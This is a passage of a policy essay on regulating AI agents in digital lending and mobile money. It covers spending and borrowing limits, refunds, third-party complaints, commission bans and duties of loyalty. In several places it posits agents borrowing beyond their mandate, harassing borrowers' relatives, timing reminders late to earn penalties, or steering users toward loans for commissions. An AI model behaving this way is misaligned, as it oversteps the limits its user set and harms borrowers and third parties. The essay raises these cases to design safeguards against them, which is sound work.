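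Identical rules can still favour large firms. A company that tested a new version every month at the higher price above would spend about $79,000 a year. This would cost 8 cents per user for a company with a million users, but almost $8 per user for one with 10,000, which is more than twice the fee on the trader's KSh 5,000 loan at 7.5%. Using a cheaper model for the tests would reduce this difference. A regulator could also run the tests itself and charge companies according to their size, so that small firms would pay less but still meet the same standard.

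A shared standard may help smaller firms. Mills argues that they face disproportionate costs when each card network and platform has its own rules for agents.

### Limits that the payment system enforces

A payment provider can refuse a payment even if the agent has decided to make it. Google's payment protocol already works this way for purchases, but it is voluntary, so it protects only the customers of companies that join. Mills wants the FCA to set minimum conditions for agents, including mandates that firms can verify, that have limits and that can be cancelled. The FCA has since said it plans a framework covering agents' identity, authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

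For mobile money, the first step would be to give the agent a separate credential. As long as the agent uses the trader's PIN, Safaricom can't set different limits for each. With its own credential, the agent could have a daily limit, a list of permitted payees and no access to Fuliza, the overdraft service, unless the trader allowed it. Otherwise the agent could put her into debt while staying within its spending limit.

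The system would also need a limit on borrowing, which loan apps never had. Lenders would have to label each payout as a loan and say whether an agent had arranged it. If the trader had set a limit of KSh 5,000, her mobile-money provider would reject a payout of KSh 8,000. The limit should cover all her agents together, because two agents with separate limits of KSh 5,000 could leave her owing KSh 10,000. She should be able to cancel an agent's access by dialling a short code, without going through the agent.

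Phone companies could probably handle the volume of payments that agents start. Alipay, the Chinese payment service, processed 120 million of them in one week of February 2026, according to Mills, though that figure doesn't show how well Alipay protects users. A phone company that earns money from overdrafts has a reason to make limits hard to find, so the regulator should set the default limit and let customers change it.

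### Complaints from people who aren't customers

Debt shaming harmed relatives and employers who had no contract with the lender. The draft AI AGENT Act would also leave such people out. It would let users, large platforms and agents complain to the FTC, but not a relative whom an agent had pestered for money. When setting a fine, the FTC would count one violation per affected user, so harassing 50 relatives of one user could count as a single violation. The bill wouldn't cover a lender's AI debt collector, because the collector doesn't act for a user.

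Carboni's *Strengthening Resilience and Financial Health through Digital Credit*, a report from the mobile operators' trade body, says lenders shouldn't try to reach a borrower's contacts to collect a debt without explicit and separate legal authorisation. The report also calls for cheap, accessible complaints systems, but describes them as serving customers.

Someone who gets a call from a loan app's debt collector can ask for the caller's name. An AI agent can contact thousands of people from changing numbers, so each message should carry a code that identifies the company responsible. The recipient could send the code to a free number without opening an account or knowing anything about the loan, and the regulator would then ask the company for its records. The regulator's reply to the recipient shouldn't confirm that the borrower owes money, because the rule is meant to prevent that disclosure.

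Even then, many people won't complain. Genasci Smith and colleagues also want companies to report serious incidents to the FTC, such as unauthorised actions and harmful departures from a user's instructions. Reportable incidents should also include unwanted contact with third parties, since an agent can harass someone while following its instructions exactly.

### Refunds when an agent goes too far

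A borrower who loses KSh 500 to her agent's mistake won't hire a lawyer. She needs a rule under which the payment provider refunds her quickly and then recovers the money from the agent's maker. If the maker can't produce a mandate that covers the payment, the provider should assume there wasn't one.

At present the provider may not have the information to decide whether a refund is due. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the customer authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Clear refund rules would also help firms. Mills expects a firm that can't tell who will bear a loss to ask the customer to confirm every step, which would make the agent much less useful.

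An unauthorised loan needs a different remedy from an unauthorised purchase. Suppose the agent borrows KSh 8,000 at 15% when its limit is KSh 5,000. The trader should be able to return the extra KSh 3,000 without paying the KSh 450 fee on it. If she has already spent it, she should still owe that amount, but not the fee. The lender shouldn't report her to a credit bureau over the part she never authorised. These rules would give lenders a reason to check the agent's mandate before paying out.

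Refunds for payments that exceed an agent's limits don't help when a fraudster tricks the agent into making a payment within them. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from the British security think tank RUSI, discusses who should bear that loss. There is a good case for the agent's maker to bear at least part of it, because the maker can improve the agent and the user can't. But if makers had to cover every loss, they might refuse to serve the people fraudsters target most.

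### Changing how companies make money

A lender can be licensed, publish every fee and still earn the most from customers who pay late. Taasi Till, a loan that Safaricom offers to small businesses, has an access fee of 2.76% and a late penalty of 1% a day for seven days, according to Carboni. On KSh 5,000, the fee is KSh 138, while the penalty can reach KSh 350. Both charges are disclosed, but an agent that learned to maximise the lender's income from such a loan might send reminders late because this would bring in more penalties.

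| Remedy | Motive it weakens | Motive it leaves | What an auditor would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on late fees | Profiting from late payment | Lending more, or charging more at the start | Loan records |
| Ban on commissions | Earning more when the user borrows | Promoting the company's own loans | Payments from lenders |
| Legal duty of loyalty | Any conflict with the user's interests | All of them, if breaches go unnoticed | The agent's choices and the offers it rejected |

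A cap on late fees moves costs from late payers to punctual ones. If Kutchova's lender in Malawi had charged only its published late fee, it would have collected about 6 kwacha less for every 100 it lent. To recover that from the 85% of borrowers who repaid in full, it would have had to raise the basic fee from 10% to roughly 17%, assuming nobody changed their behaviour. On a loan of 1,000 kwacha, a punctual borrower would have paid 170 kwacha in fees instead of 100, and someone a few days late would have paid 195 instead of 225. But borrowers and their agents could have seen nearly the whole price before choosing a loan.

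Caps on the total cost of a loan are riskier because some people would lose access to credit. If a lender had to cut its fee from 20% to 10%, it would start losing money on borrowers with between an 83% and a 91% chance of repaying. Carboni reports that 70% of adults in sub-Saharan Africa borrowed in 2024 but only 12% used formal lenders, so many of those refused would turn to family or informal lenders. Family loans are often cheaper, but they may be too small and can create obligations of their own.

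Regulators should still ask for loan records before accepting that a cap would drive lenders out of the market. Carboni says lenders commonly assume that 30% to 40% of loans will default, and typical fees couldn't cover those losses.

Commissions are easier to deal with. A ban should cover any payment that depends on whether the user borrows, how much, or from which lender, whatever the contract calls it. Instead of banning these payments, Genasci Smith and colleagues would require companies to disclose referral fees and would forbid steering that "materially" undermines the user's interests. But they argue that users can't see the options an agent rejected, which makes material harm difficult to prove. A forbidden payment is much easier to find in a company's accounts.

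A duty of loyalty could stop a bank's assistant from recommending the bank's own loans, which a ban on commissions would not do. The draft AI AGENT Act would forbid an agent from benefiting itself at its user's expense, and companies couldn't remove this duty through their terms of service. Few companies would promise this voluntarily. The Stanford Loyal Agents Initiative's *Observable Contractual Loyalty* (2026) found no such promise in any of the consumer AI terms it surveyed.

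Individual lawsuits wouldn't be enough to enforce the duty, as Genasci Smith and colleagues acknowledge, because each loss is small and hard to see. If 100,000 borrowers each paid KSh 62.50 too much because of an agent's choice of loan, they would lose KSh 6.25 million in total, but no single borrower would have a reason to sue. A regulator would have to compare thousands of the agent's choices with the offers available at the time.

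The three remedies work best together. A commission ban removes the most obvious conflict of interest for borrowers' agents, a late-fee cap does the same for lenders, and a duty of loyalty covers conflicts that nobody listed in advance. The causal studies of digital credit tested none of these remedies, so regulators should introduce a cap gradually and measure how many people lose access to loans.

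Agents that earn no commission also need another source of funding. Mills recommends a public-interest AI service to help people manage their money. Such a service could help those who can't afford a subscription. Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, is building prototypes of loyal agents with Stanford, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Loyal Agents*.

### Regulators without technical staff

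Many regulators would struggle to run these checks. Kenya's data commissioner began as her office's only employee, and the central bank has a small supervision team. The FCA is far larger, but Mills recommends that it use AI to sort firms' reports and look for patterns across companies, while people make the decisions.

Automation can help smaller regulators too. Akanji and colleagues used language models to turn each country's rules into a list of banned permissions in under two minutes instead of several hours. Regulators in different countries could also share a set of behaviour tests and add their own languages and laws.

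Another option is to use outside certifiers, as the draft AI AGENT Act would allow. The draft would bar a certifier from getting most of its revenue from any one agent company or large platform. But a certifier that got a tenth of its revenue from each of ten agent companies would meet that condition and still depend entirely on the industry it judged. Certification would also create a presumption that the company was complying, so a lenient certifier could make enforcement harder. It would be safer for the regulator to assign certifiers and pay them from a levy on the industry.

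Some of the most useful safeguards need few AI specialists. Accountants can look for commissions, and complaint handlers can answer a free phone line for relatives and employers. A small regulator could start with these while it learns to test the agents.
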